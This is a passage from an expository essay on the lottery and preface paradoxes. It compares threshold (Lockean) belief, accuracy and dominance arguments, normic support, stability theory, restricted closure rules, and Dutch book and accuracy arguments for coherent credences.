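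The preface paradox gives a similar result. In the earlier example, an author makes 300 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99. If *W* is 19, the threshold is 0.95 and each claim has an expected score of 0.99 − 0.19 = 0.8, for a total of 240. The admission that there is an error somewhere has a probability of 0.951 and an expected score of only about 0.02. So she would expect to lose only that 0.02 by having no view about whether the book contains errors, about 18 points by believing that it contains none, and 240 by withdrawing all her claims. In a much longer book the admission would be worth more, but never more than one point.

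Closure under conjunction fails on these scores because a conjunction is a separate proposition, scored like any other. For example, believing that none of tickets 1 to 3 will win has an expected score of −0.5.

Someone who compares only consistent sets of beliefs will never find that an inconsistent one scores best, whatever the values of *R* and *W*. Dorst points out that Carl Hempel, Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher had already asked what to believe given the value of truth, but that they restricted the candidates in advance, for example to closed sets. He thinks this restriction is the only reason they did not arrive at the Lockean thesis. Dorst himself admits every set of beliefs as a candidate and chooses among them by accuracy.

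### Avoiding beliefs that are sure to do worse

Expected scores require probabilities, and a person may not have precise credences. The title character of Easwaran's paper is a fictional author who has written a carefully researched book with a preface admitting that it contains an error. Her colleagues advise her to drop outright belief and speak only of credences. She wonders what credences are supposed to be, why they should obey the rules of probability and how a human mind could hold infinitely precise ones. She would rather defend her beliefs without using credences.

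Her defence compares how sets of beliefs score in each possible world. One set dominates another if it scores at least as well in every world and better in at least one. A person can see that her beliefs are dominated without knowing which world is actual. Easwaran therefore proposes that a rational person's beliefs are never dominated, and cites a joint paper with Branden Fitelson, *Accuracy, Coherence, and Evidence*, for a fuller argument.

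Suppose someone is certain that exactly one of three horses will win a race. If she believes of each horse that it will lose, and also that one of them will win, she is right three times and wrong once, so she scores 3*R* − *W* whichever horse wins. If she believes only that one of them will win, she scores *R*. Her inconsistent beliefs therefore dominate the cautious one when *W* is less than 2*R*, and the cautious one dominates when *W* is greater.

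This norm keeps some logical standards. It excludes believing both a proposition and its negation, because that always scores *R* − *W*, which is less than the 0 for suspending judgement. It also requires people to believe what follows from any single belief. If someone believes that her keys are in her coat pocket but does not believe that they are in her coat, she would do at least as well by replacing the first belief with the second. Both are true if the keys are in the pocket and false if they are not in the coat, but only the belief about the coat is true if the keys have slipped into the lining.

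The norm doesn't require consistency. Easwaran shows this with a probability function that gives every possible world some chance of being actual. Suppose a set contains every proposition whose probability is above *W*/(*R* + *W*) and none whose probability is below it. By the earlier derivation, no set has a higher expected score. A set that dominated it would have a higher expected score, because it would never score lower and would score higher in at least one world with some chance of being actual. So nothing dominates the original set, even if it is inconsistent, as it is in the three-horse example when *W* is less than 2*R*.

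Many consistent sets also meet the norm. If someone believes everything that is true in one possible world and nothing else, her beliefs are consistent and no other set could do better in that world, so none dominates hers. But a consistent set that leaves questions open may be dominated. For example, the ticket-holder who suspends judgement about every ticket has dominated beliefs.

For Easwaran, the probabilities are only a tool for showing that a set of beliefs isn't dominated, and they need not be anyone's credences. Dorst instead argues that belief is just sufficiently high credence. Easwaran's approach assumes less about people's minds but also rules out fewer mistakes. Someone who believes, without evidence, that ticket 7 will win and all the others will lose has a perfect score if she is right, so her beliefs are not dominated. To explain what is wrong with them, we have to appeal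 to the odds.

### The same threshold in bets and plans

A belief with these scores resembles a bet. Someone who pays $9 for a bet that returns $10 if ticket 1 loses will gain $1 or lose $9, which are the values of *R* and *W* in the lottery. In 2021 Daniel Rothschild used this connection to characterise threshold belief in terms of betting alone, and *Dutch Strategies Accuracy Dominance Lockean Beliefs and their Plannings* restates his results. His bettor will buy a bet at the threshold price on anything she believes and sell one at that price on anything she does not.

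The ticket-holder who has no beliefs about the tickets would therefore sell a bet on each ticket for $9 that pays $10 if the ticket loses. She takes in $180 and pays out $190 on the nineteen losing tickets, so she loses $10 whichever ticket wins. That loss equals the gap between her score and the score of the person who believes every ticket will lose. Rothschild proved that a bettor avoids every guaranteed loss of this kind exactly when some probability function gives at least *t* to everything she believes and at most *t* to everything she does not. This condition is stricter than representability, which ignores the propositions a person does not believe.

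He also proved that a bettor faces a guaranteed loss if and only if, on at least one scoring with the same threshold, some rival set of beliefs would score better than hers in every world. These scorings may give some propositions more weight than others, as long as they keep the ratio of *W* to *R* fixed.

The 2025 paper extends the derivation to plans for revising beliefs, which assign a set of beliefs to each piece of evidence that might come in. Judged by a person's present credences, the most accurate plan is to believe whatever is probable enough given what she learns. This follows from applying the derivation separately to each possible piece of evidence. The paper also proves a version of this result for people who bet both before and after the evidence arrives.

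In the lottery, suppose the ticket-holder may learn that the winner is one of tickets 1 to 5. Each of those tickets would then have a 0.8 probability of losing, and the other fifteen would be certain to lose. She should plan to keep her beliefs that those fifteen will lose and drop the other five, which would raise her score from 10 to 15. So she can tolerate an inconsistency now and still resolve it later. As evidence narrows down where the error lies, the beliefs that might be false become less probable, and at some point she should give them up.

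### A stronger kind of belief

Dorst accepts that belief, in his sense, is often just a best guess. Someone who hears that there is a 70 per cent chance of rain may think it will rain without ruling out sunshine or using rain as a premise in her reasoning. He reserves those roles for being sure, which he equates with a credence of 1, and he notes that propositions with probability 1 are always consistent and closed under entailment. A critic could therefore accept the whole accuracy argument but reply that it excuses only inconsistent guesses, and that the demand for consistency always applied to a stronger attitude.

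Littlejohn argues for tolerance with a stronger notion of belief, which he identifies by its role in our emotions. A visitor who dislikes dogs may fear that there is one in the yard or be upset that there is one, depending on whether she believes it. Like Nelkin, he denies that odds alone can justify this kind of belief. If all but one of the prisoners in a yard attacked a guard, and Uncle Vic was in the yard, it would be unreasonable to blame him on those odds alone, however many prisoners there were. If Aunt Agnes writes that she saw him take part, it is reasonable to blame him, even if his guilt is less probable given her letter than given the odds. Littlejohn explains this by the fact that a letter, unlike bare odds, can give people knowledge. On this view, the lottery doesn't support tolerance.

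The preface paradox still gives a reason to think that it can be rational to hold beliefs known to be inconsistent. Suppose a woman receives a hundred letters from trusted relatives, each reporting a different death and each with a 0.95 probability of being accurate. It is reasonable for her to believe each letter and to grieve, although the expected number of mistaken letters is five. Then a reliable source reports that exactly one letter is mistaken, which raises the probability that any given letter is accurate to 0.99. If rational beliefs had to be consistent, she could no longer rationally believe all the letters and the new report. Yet the report is good news, because she has made one mistake instead of the expected five. Littlejohn argues that if it was rational to believe each letter before the report, it must be rational afterwards, when each belief is more likely to be true and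 to be knowledge.

Someone who accepts closure can point out that the news changes what the recipient's beliefs entail. Before it arrives, they entail that all hundred letters are accurate. Afterwards, the report and any ninety-nine letters entail that the remaining one is mistaken, so the recipient could argue against each letter in turn. But even before the news, closure requires the recipient to believe that all hundred letters are accurate, which has a probability of only about 0.6 per cent if the errors are independent. The writer of the 300 claims faces the same problem. So the example will mainly persuade people who are already willing to restrict closure.

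Martin Smith defends consistency by comparing belief with criminal conviction. During a riot, a hundred people carry televisions out of a shop, and the till shows that only one of them paid. Smith argues that convicting all hundred would amount to deliberately convicting an innocent person, whether or not anyone knows who that person is. Littlejohn replies that, for belief, this knowledge does make a difference. If someone who received a hundred letters knew which one was mistaken and still believed it, she would be believing something she knew to be false. If she knows only that one of them is mistaken, then for each letter she is choosing between suspending judgement and holding a belief that is 99 per cent likely to be true.

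His reply assumes that we should assess beliefs one at a time, and that a flaw in the collection matters only if it makes individual beliefs less likely to be true or to be knowledge. The accuracy argument relies on a similar assumption, since it involves adding up the scores of separate beliefs. Someone who thinks a body of beliefs can be defective as a whole will reject both assumptions.

### Objections to the scores

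A critic might therefore deny that scores add up, because the value of a belief may depend on what else a person believes. Dorst tries to show that this would make no difference. Imagine someone who starts with no beliefs and considers propositions one at a time. Believing the last one will raise her total score by some amount if it is true and lower it by some amount if it is false. These amounts may depend on her other beliefs, but they still determine a threshold for that proposition. Any proposition could have come last, and the order in which she considers them should not affect what it is rational for her to believe. Dorst concludes that every proposition has its own threshold, which does not depend on her other beliefs.

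If an inconsistent set of beliefs loses 0.6 points, believing that every ticket in the lottery will lose scores 9.4. The best option is then to leave out one ticket, which scores 9.5 on average. A person who goes through the tickets in order will stop after believing that each of the first nineteen will lose. Which ticket she leaves out depends only on the order, and Dorst thinks such arbitrariness can't be rational.

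Someone who values consistency could answer that leaving out any one ticket is permissible, just as taking any one of the identical cans is. She would have more trouble explaining why inconsistency should lose points at all. The score already counts every false belief, so the penalty does not measure truth. The two sides therefore disagree about whether inconsistency is bad apart from the false beliefs that come with it, and using the additive score assumes that it is not.

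Another objection is that some truths are worth more than others. A physicist who wants to know whether black holes destroy information gains little from learning that a garbage disposal destroys spoons, though a detective looking for a murder weapon might gain a lot. Dorst agrees and lets *R* and *W* vary with the proposition and the context. Multiplying both by the same number doesn't change the threshold for belief, but raising *R* alone lowers it. *Dutch Strategies Accuracy Dominance Lockean Beliefs and their Plannings* notes that Levi thought it better to believe truths with more informational content. The belief that ticket 7 will win is much more informative than the belief that it will lose, so it might deserve a larger reward. But if *W* is 9 and the ticket has a 0.05 probability of winning, *R* would have to reach 171 for that belief to be worthwhile. Even then, the ticket-holder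 would do best to believe that each of the other tickets will lose. Rewarding informative beliefs does not, in general, make a person's beliefs consistent.

Variable thresholds make the theory harder to test. In one of Dorst's examples, Steve holds 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery and 520 other people hold one each. When asked who will win, most people would say they think Steve will, even though he will probably lose. Dorst suggests that the question makes a wrong guess about the winner less bad. If *W* falls from 2 to 0.923 while *R* stays at 1, the threshold for believing that Steve will win falls from 2/3 to 0.48. He also requires the threshold for the opposite belief to rise, so that it is never rational to believe both that Steve will win and that he will lose. But if each proposition has its own threshold in each context, almost any pattern of beliefs might seem to fit some choice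 of thresholds. Dorst replies that the questions people are trying to answer set the thresholds. This helps only if an observer can identify people's priorities without looking at the beliefs those priorities are supposed to explain.

The derivation also assumes that a person's credences are coherent. Philosophers defend this with a dominance argument about credences, but Pettigrew, in *Accuracy and the credence-belief connection*, points out that if beliefs also count towards a person's accuracy, the argument no longer shows that incoherent credences are always part of a dominated state of mind. Dorst replies that we should first hold the person's beliefs fixed and show that some coherent credences would be more accurate than her incoherent ones. We can then ask which beliefs fit those coherent credences.

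None of this determines how large *W* should be compared with *R*. James thought that a person's "passional nature" settled the balance between seeking truth and avoiding error, and Easwaran likewise treats the two numbers as the believer's own values. Two people with the same evidence and the same credences could then rationally differ about what to believe. That may be hard to accept, but the case for tolerating some inconsistency does not depend on the exact ratio. In a lottery with *n* tickets, a person who believes of each ticket that it will lose scores (*n* − 1)*R* − *W* whichever ticket wins, which is better than suspending judgement about all of them if *n* is greater than 1 + *W*/*R*. If she thinks that a false belief is 999 times as bad as a true one is good, she does better by holding the inconsistent beliefs in any lottery with more than 1,000 tickets. To rule out such cases,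 she would have to treat error as infinitely bad, and then she could believe only what she was certain of.

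## Why do others hold that rational beliefs must be consistent?

The accuracy argument for tolerating inconsistency relies on scoring each belief separately and adding up the scores. Its opponents reply that people combine their beliefs to plan, explain and argue, and that inconsistent beliefs are poorly suited to these uses, however well each one scores.

### Beliefs as premises

A man catching a train believes that it leaves at 9.10, that the walk to the station takes twenty minutes and that his watch is right. He concludes that he must leave by 8.50 without working out how probable it is that all three beliefs are true. Someone with only credences would have to track the doubt about each premise and how those doubts combine. Lissia and Sprenger (2024), in *The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox*, think that we have outright beliefs as well as credences in order to pick out the propositions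 we regard as true, so reasoning with them should obey at least some laws of logic. If the man had to check how probable every combination of his beliefs was before using it, having beliefs would save him no trouble.

The philosopher Mark Kaplan, who began defending consistency in 1981, also argues from the way people criticise one another. A barrister who shows that a witness's five statements cannot all be true damages his testimony, even if she can't tell which statement is false. The witness can't undo the damage by answering that each statement is very probable, though it seems he could if inconsistent beliefs could be rational.

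Christensen replies that coherent credences already explain why such criticism has force. Suppose the witness has a credence of 0.99 in each of his five statements and treats them as independent. When the barrister proves that they cannot all be true, his credence in each should fall to about 0.80. If belief requires a credence of at least 0.95, he should then stop believing them. A proof that fifty such statements conflict would lower his credence in each only to about 0.975, so he could go on believing them all. With these figures, he can keep all his beliefs whenever it takes 23 or more statements to produce the conflict.

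Kaplan's side can point to a historian who reconstructs a man's movements from fifty documents. A critic proves that her fifty statements together put him in Paris and Vienna on the same night. On the tolerant view, she may go on believing each statement even though she knows they can't all be true. She shouldn't use all fifty as premises at once, but she can't work out from her outright beliefs which smaller combinations are safe. She has to go back to her credences, so her outright beliefs no longer save her any work. A defender of tolerance can accept this and still think, as Littlejohn does about the visitor's book, that the alternatives are worse.

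John MacFarlane took a position between the two in 2004. As Lissia and Sprenger report it, he thought that the author in the preface case is "not entirely as [he] ought to be" and has an obligation to make his beliefs coherent. In MacFarlane's view, the author should do this by gathering more evidence until he finds a false belief, rather than by just dropping some of his beliefs. Lissia and Sprenger object that there may be no more sources to consult. Consistency would then be an aim that a reasonable person cannot always achieve, and many who tolerate inconsistency could agree with that.

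Defenders of consistency disagree about which of the author's beliefs should go. In two articles in the 1990s, Sharon Ryan argued that the evidence entitles the author to believe only that the book might contain an error, which is compatible with every claim in it. But John Passmore went further in the preface to *A Hundred Years of Philosophy* (1957), writing that the book contained a large number of errors, and an author with Makinson's experience of past errors has good evidence for saying this. Other defenders would give up the claims instead. Lai counts Nelkin and Keith DeRose among the philosophers who deny that the author is fully justified in believing each claim. But if a record of past mistakes were enough to undermine well-checked claims, few careful books would contain any justified claims.

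### When high odds are not enough

Nelkin rejects the lottery beliefs because she holds that odds alone cannot make a belief rational. Martin Smith explains this restriction with what he calls normic support. Suppose a woman reads in a newspaper that ticket 512 has won a lottery with a million tickets. She believes it, although newspapers misprint results more often than one time in a million. If the report is wrong, there must be some explanation, such as a typing error. If she had instead bought ticket 7 and it had won, nothing would need explaining, because some ticket had to win. Evidence normically supports a proposition when, given that evidence, the proposition's falsehood would need more explanation than its truth.

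Normic support satisfies both consistency and closure. Possible situations can be ranked by how much explanation they need, with the most normal needing the least. A person has normic support for exactly those propositions that are true in all the most normal situations compatible with her evidence. If *p* and *q* are each true in all of these situations, so is "*p* and *q*". And since there is at least one such situation, everything she has support for could be true together.

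The preface case remains difficult. Suppose the host's last guest writes in the visitor's book that one of the earlier entries is mistaken. This is testimony, so Nelkin's restriction doesn't stop the host from believing it. But at least one guest must have made a mistake. On Smith's account, if all such mistakes are equally abnormal, the most normal situations are those with just one. A different guest, possibly the last, is wrong in each of these situations. No entry is true in all of them, so the host should believe none. Her beliefs would then be consistent, but giving up every entry is the overreaction that Littlejohn wanted to avoid.

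An author with 300 claims has a similar problem. If an error-free book is the most normal outcome given her evidence, she can rationally believe that all her claims are true, though the probability of that is about 0.05. If her record makes an error-free book abnormal, and no claim is more suspect than the others, she cannot rationally believe any of them. The low probability would not trouble Smith, who denies that probability is the right guide to belief, but it will trouble many people.

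Nelkin and Smith both look beyond probability to the kind of evidence a person has. Douven and Timothy Williamson's 2006 generalisation of the lottery paradox suggests why defenders of consistency do this. It concerns formal conditions for belief, which depend only on probabilities and logical relations. Suppose that such a condition allows a woman to believe that the winner of a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets is not among tickets 1 to 5. Relabelling the tickets changes neither the probabilities nor the logical relations, so she may also believe that the winner is not among tickets 6 to 10, and likewise for each of the 200 groups of five. By closure, she may believe that no ticket will win.

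The groups of five are only an example. Any proposition about the draw that is less than certain is false if some particular ticket wins, and relabelling the tickets produces a matching proposition that is false if any other chosen ticket wins. Together these propositions rule out every ticket. So when there are finitely many equally probable possibilities, a formal condition that respects closure and consistency allows people to believe only what is certain. Adding a requirement about probabilities to a belief threshold therefore cannot solve the problem for a fair lottery. But relabelling works only if the possibilities are equally probable, so a formal theory could still allow uncertain beliefs when they are not.

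### Beliefs that survive new evidence

*Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* discusses two recent accounts of how outright belief relates to probability, including the stability theory that Leitgeb (2014) presents in *The Stability Theory of Belief*. On this theory, a rational person believes a proposition exactly when it would remain more probable than not given any evidence consistent with her beliefs.

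If there are finitely many possibilities, the strongest thing a person believes is stable when even the least probable possibility it leaves open is more probable than all the possibilities it excludes combined. The most damaging evidence compatible with the belief would eliminate every open possibility except the least probable one, and none of the excluded ones. The belief would then remain more probable than not only if the remaining open possibility were more probable than all the excluded ones combined.

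Suppose a woman has lost her umbrella. She thinks there is a 0.6 probability that she left it at the office, 0.3 that she left it on the train and 0.1 that she left it in a café.

| Strongest belief | Its probability | Least probable place left open | Total for excluded places | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Office or train | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Office or café | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | No |
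| Office, train or café | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | Yes |

Any belief that excludes the office also fails the test. If her strongest belief is "office or train", her threshold is 0.9, and everything she believes follows from that one proposition. Her beliefs are therefore consistent and closed. With a threshold of 0.65, closure would fail. She would believe "office or train" (0.9) and "office or café" (0.7), which together entail that the umbrella is at the office, but the probability of that is 0.6, below her threshold. Leitgeb keeps the Lockean thesis, consistency and closure together by excluding thresholds like 0.65. The stable options in the umbrella case are 0.6, 0.9 and 1, and on his view the choice among them depends on the context, including what is at stake and what the person is paying attention to.

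A fair lottery offers no such choice. Ruling out a win for even one ticket excludes a possibility exactly as probable as each of those left open, so the test fails. The only stable belief is that some ticket will win, and the threshold is 1. The ticket-holder may not believe that any particular ticket will lose, so the paradox does not arise.

On this view, whether someone may believe that a ticket will lose can depend on whether the tickets have equal chances. In a lottery with three tickets whose chances of winning are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the holder of the third ticket may believe that it will lose, which has a probability of 0.9. Someone with one ticket in a fair lottery of a million may not believe that it will lose, although the probability is 0.999999. Nelkin and Smith would reject both beliefs, because both people have only the odds to go on.

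A more serious problem for Leitgeb is that what people may believe depends on how they divide up the possibilities. Suppose someone holds ticket 7 in a fair lottery of 1,000 tickets. If she asks only whether it will win, there are two possibilities, with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.999, and her belief that it will lose is stable. If she asks which of the thousand tickets will win, that belief is not stable. Leitgeb's defenders can answer that considering each ticket separately is the natural way to think about a lottery.

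This answer doesn't help with irrelevant questions. Suppose the woman with the lost umbrella begins to wonder how a die will land in a game next door. She now has eighteen possibilities, and "on the train, and the die lands six" has a probability of only 0.05. That is less than the 0.1 she gives to the café, so "office or train" is no longer stable. She may no longer believe anything about the umbrella that she isn't certain of, even though the die has nothing to do with it and her credences about where she left it haven't changed. A defender of the theory has to say either that she should ignore the die or that thinking about it really does make her belief irrational. Anyone who measures the stability of a language model's beliefs also has to decide how to divide the possibilities.

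How the possibilities are divided matters just as much for the author with 300 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99. If she distinguishes every combination of true and false claims, each additional error makes a combination 99 times less probable, but there are so many combinations with more errors that their total probability is nearly always higher than that of any one combination with fewer. The only uncertain thing she may believe is that at least one of her claims is true. If she asks only how many are false, she may believe that at most six are, which has a probability of about 0.967.

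Neither division lets her believe any particular claim in her own book. Lissia and Sprenger attribute to Leitgeb a solution of this form, in which the author believes only that a certain number of the claims are true. Like the earlier critics Gustavo Cevolani and Gerhard Schurz, they find it unsatisfactory. A historian who has spent years showing that the Donation of Constantine is a forgery believes that it is one, and that belief seems reasonable.

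### Do the author's beliefs really conflict?

Other defenders of consistency let the author keep both the claims and the preface and deny that they conflict. Jacquette (2008), in *Logic of the Preface Paradox*, argues that the apparent contradiction comes from mixing up two kinds of evidence. The author relies on her own checking and on the referees when she says that her book is probably free of errors, and on her experience with earlier books when she says that it probably contains some. Jacquette indexes each probability to the evidence behind it, so the two statements no longer contradict each other. Similarly, he argues, a conservative may be highly likely to become the next prime minister given that the parties have always alternated, but not given the exit polls, and it is not a logical mistake to accept both statements.

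But a person deciding what to believe has all her evidence at once. Jacquette grants that the paradox returns if a single probability function takes all the evidence into account. He replies that one body of evidence will normally outweigh the other, and he expects the evidence of error to be the stronger. For the 300 claims it is, since the probability that the book contains an error is 0.95 and the probability that it contains none is 0.05. The author should then believe that the book contains an error and not that it is error-free.

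This does not help Makinson's author, whose separate beliefs in each claim conflict with the preface even though he never had to believe that the whole book was free of errors. Jacquette could index those beliefs too, so that the author believes only that each claim is probable given certain documents. His beliefs would then be consistent, but they would be about how well the documents support his claims, and the paradox concerns his beliefs about history itself.

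Lai argues that the author's beliefs are consistent however her mind is organised. In Lai's view, the demand for consistency assumes that a person's beliefs form a single system that is always available to guide her, but real people don't seem to work like this. In one of Lai's examples, someone learns that severe weather has cancelled the afternoon's classes, sets off for the gym and finds it closed for the same reason. He is embarrassed because he already believed enough to expect this. A natural explanation is that people keep their beliefs in separate fragments, which guide them on different occasions.

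If the author's mind is fragmented in this way, Lai argues, a requirement for unified minds does not apply to her. If her mind is unified and she has every claim and its justification in view at once, Lai thinks the author would have no reason to admit an error, just as she would have none if her book had only two sentences. Either way, she doesn't rationally hold beliefs that violate the requirement.

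The argument about the unified mind conflicts with the arithmetic. If a book makes two independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99, the chance that it contains an error is about 0.02, so it would be odd for the author to admit to one. With 300 such claims the chance is about 0.95. Remembering every claim and all the evidence perfectly would not reduce it, because the evidence still leaves a 1 per cent doubt about each claim. Lai replies that worrying about evidence one has never encountered leads to scepticism. Someone could doubt that the room she has just left still has furniture in it, because a very skilled thief might have taken it. But an error rate of one in a hundred is much more ordinary than such a theft, and allowing for it in the book as a whole leaves the author's credence in each claim at 0.99.

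The argument about the fragmented mind shows at most that the author is not at fault. Whether some propositions can all be true depends on the propositions, not on where the mind stores them.

John Williams gives a version of the preface paradox without a book. Suppose that whenever a woman has looked back over her past opinions, she has found that some were false. She therefore believes that at least one of her other beliefs is false, so her beliefs cannot all be true. Jacquette criticises Williams for defending rational inconsistency by giving up closure under conjunction.

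Fragmentation doesn't remove the inconsistency, because her admission is about all her other beliefs, whichever fragments they belong to. Lai could say that the demand for consistency does not apply to her, but then her beliefs would be inconsistent without her being irrational, which is what defenders of tolerance claim. Indexing doesn't remove the inconsistency either. Her evidence for the admission is a record of past mistakes, while her evidence for the other beliefs comes from perception, testimony and much else. But her total evidence supports the admission and each of the other beliefs, since the record makes it nearly certain that some belief is wrong without singling one out.

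Williams's version also avoids the objection that closure turns tolerated inconsistency into a flat contradiction, because the woman cannot list all her other beliefs, let alone join them in a single thought. A defender of consistency can still say that her beliefs fall short of an ideal. But she has no way of finding all her false beliefs, so her only practical way to become consistent is to give up the admission, for which she has excellent evidence.

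### Combining only what one does not reject

Lissia and Sprenger look for a compromise between unrestricted closure and the Lockean thesis. They first show that the preface paradox arises even without closure under conjunction. Suppose an author makes three claims and believes that at least one is false. This belief is logically equivalent to "if claim 3 is true, then if claim 2 is true, claim 1 is false", where "if *p*, then *q*" rules out only the case in which *p* is true and *q* is false. Since the author believes claim 3, he can infer that if claim 2 is true, claim 1 is false. Since he also believes claim 2, he can infer that claim 1 is false, which contradicts his belief in claim 1. He has used only modus ponens, the rule that leads from *p* and "if *p*, then *q*" to *q*. To keep all his beliefs without contradicting himself, he must restrict that rule too.

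Their restriction comes from the logic of obligation. In their example, a historian called Laura suffers from perfectionism, and her therapist recommends leaving one deliberate mistake in her next book. She ought to include a mistake somewhere, but for each important claim she ought to report it correctly. The logician Lou Goble developed a system for such conflicts in which people may combine obligations only if it is permissible to fulfil them together. Lissia and Sprenger apply the same idea to belief. A person rejects a proposition if she believes its negation, and three of their rules apply only when she does not reject something:

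- If she believes *p* and believes *q*, she also believes "*p* and *q*", unless she rejects "*p* and *q*".
- If she believes *p* and believes "if *p*, then *q*", she also believes *q*, unless she rejects "*p* and *q*".
- If she believes *p*, she also believes whatever *p* entails, unless she rejects *p*.

The third condition makes no difference to someone who never believes both a proposition and its negation, because she does not reject anything she believes. For her, the conditions restrict only conjunction and modus ponens. An author who thinks that his book has one mistake, but doesn't know where, can believe every claim, every conjunction of all but one of them, and the admission in the preface. He rejects the conjunction of all his claims, so he cannot take the last step to a contradiction.

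These rules are compatible with only one half of the Lockean thesis. Suppose a person's threshold is 0.95 and she has a credence of 0.96 in each of two independent propositions. Their conjunction has a probability of about 0.92. If high credence were necessary for belief, she could not believe the conjunction. She could not reject it either, because its negation has a probability of only 0.08. But under the first rule, if she does not reject it, she believes it. Lissia and Sprenger therefore treat high credence as sufficient for belief but not necessary. They think it is reasonable to accept some less probable beliefs in return for being able to reason from one's beliefs. They set a lower limit of 1 − *t*, so a person with a threshold of 0.95 rejects anything with a probability below 0.05.

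That limit is very low. The author with 300 independent claims could believe the conjunction of any 298 of them, which has a probability of just over 0.05, without breaking any of the rules. Lissia and Sprenger also prove that, as long as he does not believe contradictory pairs, he must either believe or reject each conjunction of his claims, so he cannot suspend judgement about any of them. Someone in his position might well want to suspend judgement about whether a hundred of the claims are all true, which has a probability of about 0.37. A rule that limited how much doubt people may accumulate would let him do so, but it would depend on probabilities, and Lissia and Sprenger want the rules for reasoning with beliefs to be independent of them.

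In the lottery, where a person's evidence consists only of odds, Lissia and Sprenger add the requirement that she should not believe anything less probable than its negation. They prove that if she believes of any ticket that it will lose, she must believe everything with a probability above one half. In a lottery of 1,000 tickets, for example, she must believe that the winner is among tickets 1 to 501. They find this reasonable because they think belief should follow the more probable side when the evidence is purely statistical. Nelkin and Smith hold almost the opposite view of such evidence.

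Lissia and Sprenger's rules prevent a person from believing a contradiction and, in the cases they consider, from believing both a proposition and its negation, but three of her beliefs can still conflict. In the lottery, the rules require her to believe that the winner is among tickets 1 to 600, that it is among tickets 401 to 1,000, and that it is not among tickets 401 to 600. No draw could make all three true. The Lockean thesis with a threshold of 0.95 never allows an inconsistent set of fewer than twenty beliefs, so in this case the compromise permits a much more obvious inconsistency than the simple threshold does.

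## Could coherent credences replace outright belief?

Defenders and opponents of consistency disagree about which outright beliefs a rational person may combine. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought that a theory of rationality could do without outright beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, he argued in 1970 that we should stop asking whether a credence is high enough for belief. On this view, a rational person needs only credences that are coherent and fit her evidence. According to Buchak's *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, Christensen comes close to agreeing in his 2004 book, since he finds outright belief a useful notion but doubts that it captures anything important about rationality.

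Without outright beliefs, neither paradox can arise, and the ticket-holder can still act on her credences. If the prize is $500 and there are 1,000 tickets, hers is worth 50 cents on average, so she should sell it to anyone who offers a dollar. Buchak, who rejects the credence-only view, grants that credences can explain everything a person should do about a lottery.

### Two arguments for coherence

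Suppose a man has a credence of 0.6 that his train will be late and 0.6 that it will not. He should then regard 60 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the train is late, and for a bet that pays $1 if it is not. If he buys both, he pays $1.20 and gets back $1, so he loses 20 cents whether or not the train is late. If both credences were 0.4, he would sell the two bets for 80 cents and pay out $1, again losing 20 cents. He can avoid a sure loss on such bets only if his two credences sum to 1.

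Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this Dutch book argument in the 1920s and 1930s. Its central theorem is that anyone whose credences break the rules of probability can face a set of bets, each fair by her own credences, that together lose money in every possible world. The converse, that coherent credences rule out such a set, also holds, and *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* notes that it is easy to prove using expectations. By a coherent person's own credences, each bet at her fair price has an expected gain of zero, so any combination of them does too. No combination can therefore lose money in every possible world, because its expected gain would then be negative.

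A person who hates gambling might refuse the bets, however confident she was. A deeper worry is that losing money is a practical failing rather than a mistake about the world. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, notes that the argument connects beliefs to preferences, which do not clearly belong to the study of knowledge. He and others have tried to restate it without this practical element. The bets can be taken as a symptom of inconsistency, because the man values a pair of bets at $1.20 when logic alone guarantees that it is worth $1.

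In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce offered an argument based on accuracy rather than bets. On this view, a credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the proposition is true, and to 0 if it is false. The Brier score, a common measure, squares each credence's distance from the truth and adds up the results, so lower scores are better.

| Credences in "late" and "not late" | Score if the train is late | Score if it is not late |
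|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

The man can see in advance that credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would be more accurate whatever happens. If each pair of credences is a point on a square, the two possible truths are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between them. The nearest point on that line to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), and the path to it meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, moving there brings him closer to both corners and lowers his score by 0.02, the square of the distance he moves. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is certain to be more accurate.

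The result depends on how we measure accuracy. If we add the distances without squaring them, both pairs score 1 whatever the train does, and the argument fails. But under that measure, someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain would expect an error of 0.7(1 − *x*) + 0.3*x* from holding a credence of *x*, which is smallest when *x* is 1. So she would expect to do best by becoming certain of rain, although her evidence doesn't support certainty. With squared distances, her expected error is smallest at 0.7, the credence she already has. A measure is called strictly proper if anyone with coherent credences expects them to do better than any alternative. Strictly proper measures are now the most common choice in these arguments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*.

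### Coherence without consistency, and the reverse

The writer who makes 300 independent claims has coherent credences but, at a threshold of 0.95, inconsistent beliefs. Someone can also have consistent beliefs and incoherent credences. Suppose a woman with the same threshold knows that a lottery has twenty tickets and exactly one winner, but gives each ticket a 0.1 chance of winning. Her credence that any particular ticket will lose is 0.9, which is too low for belief, so her only outright belief about the draw is that some ticket will win. That belief is consistent, but her credences are badly incoherent. She would pay ten cents for a dollar bet on each ticket, spending $2 to win $1.

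If she corrects her credences by giving each ticket a 0.05 chance of winning, her credence that each will lose rises to 0.95. Under the Lockean thesis she should then believe of each ticket that it will lose, so making her credences coherent makes her beliefs inconsistent. Someone who insists on both coherent credences and consistent beliefs has to reject the Lockean thesis or accept a threshold of 1.

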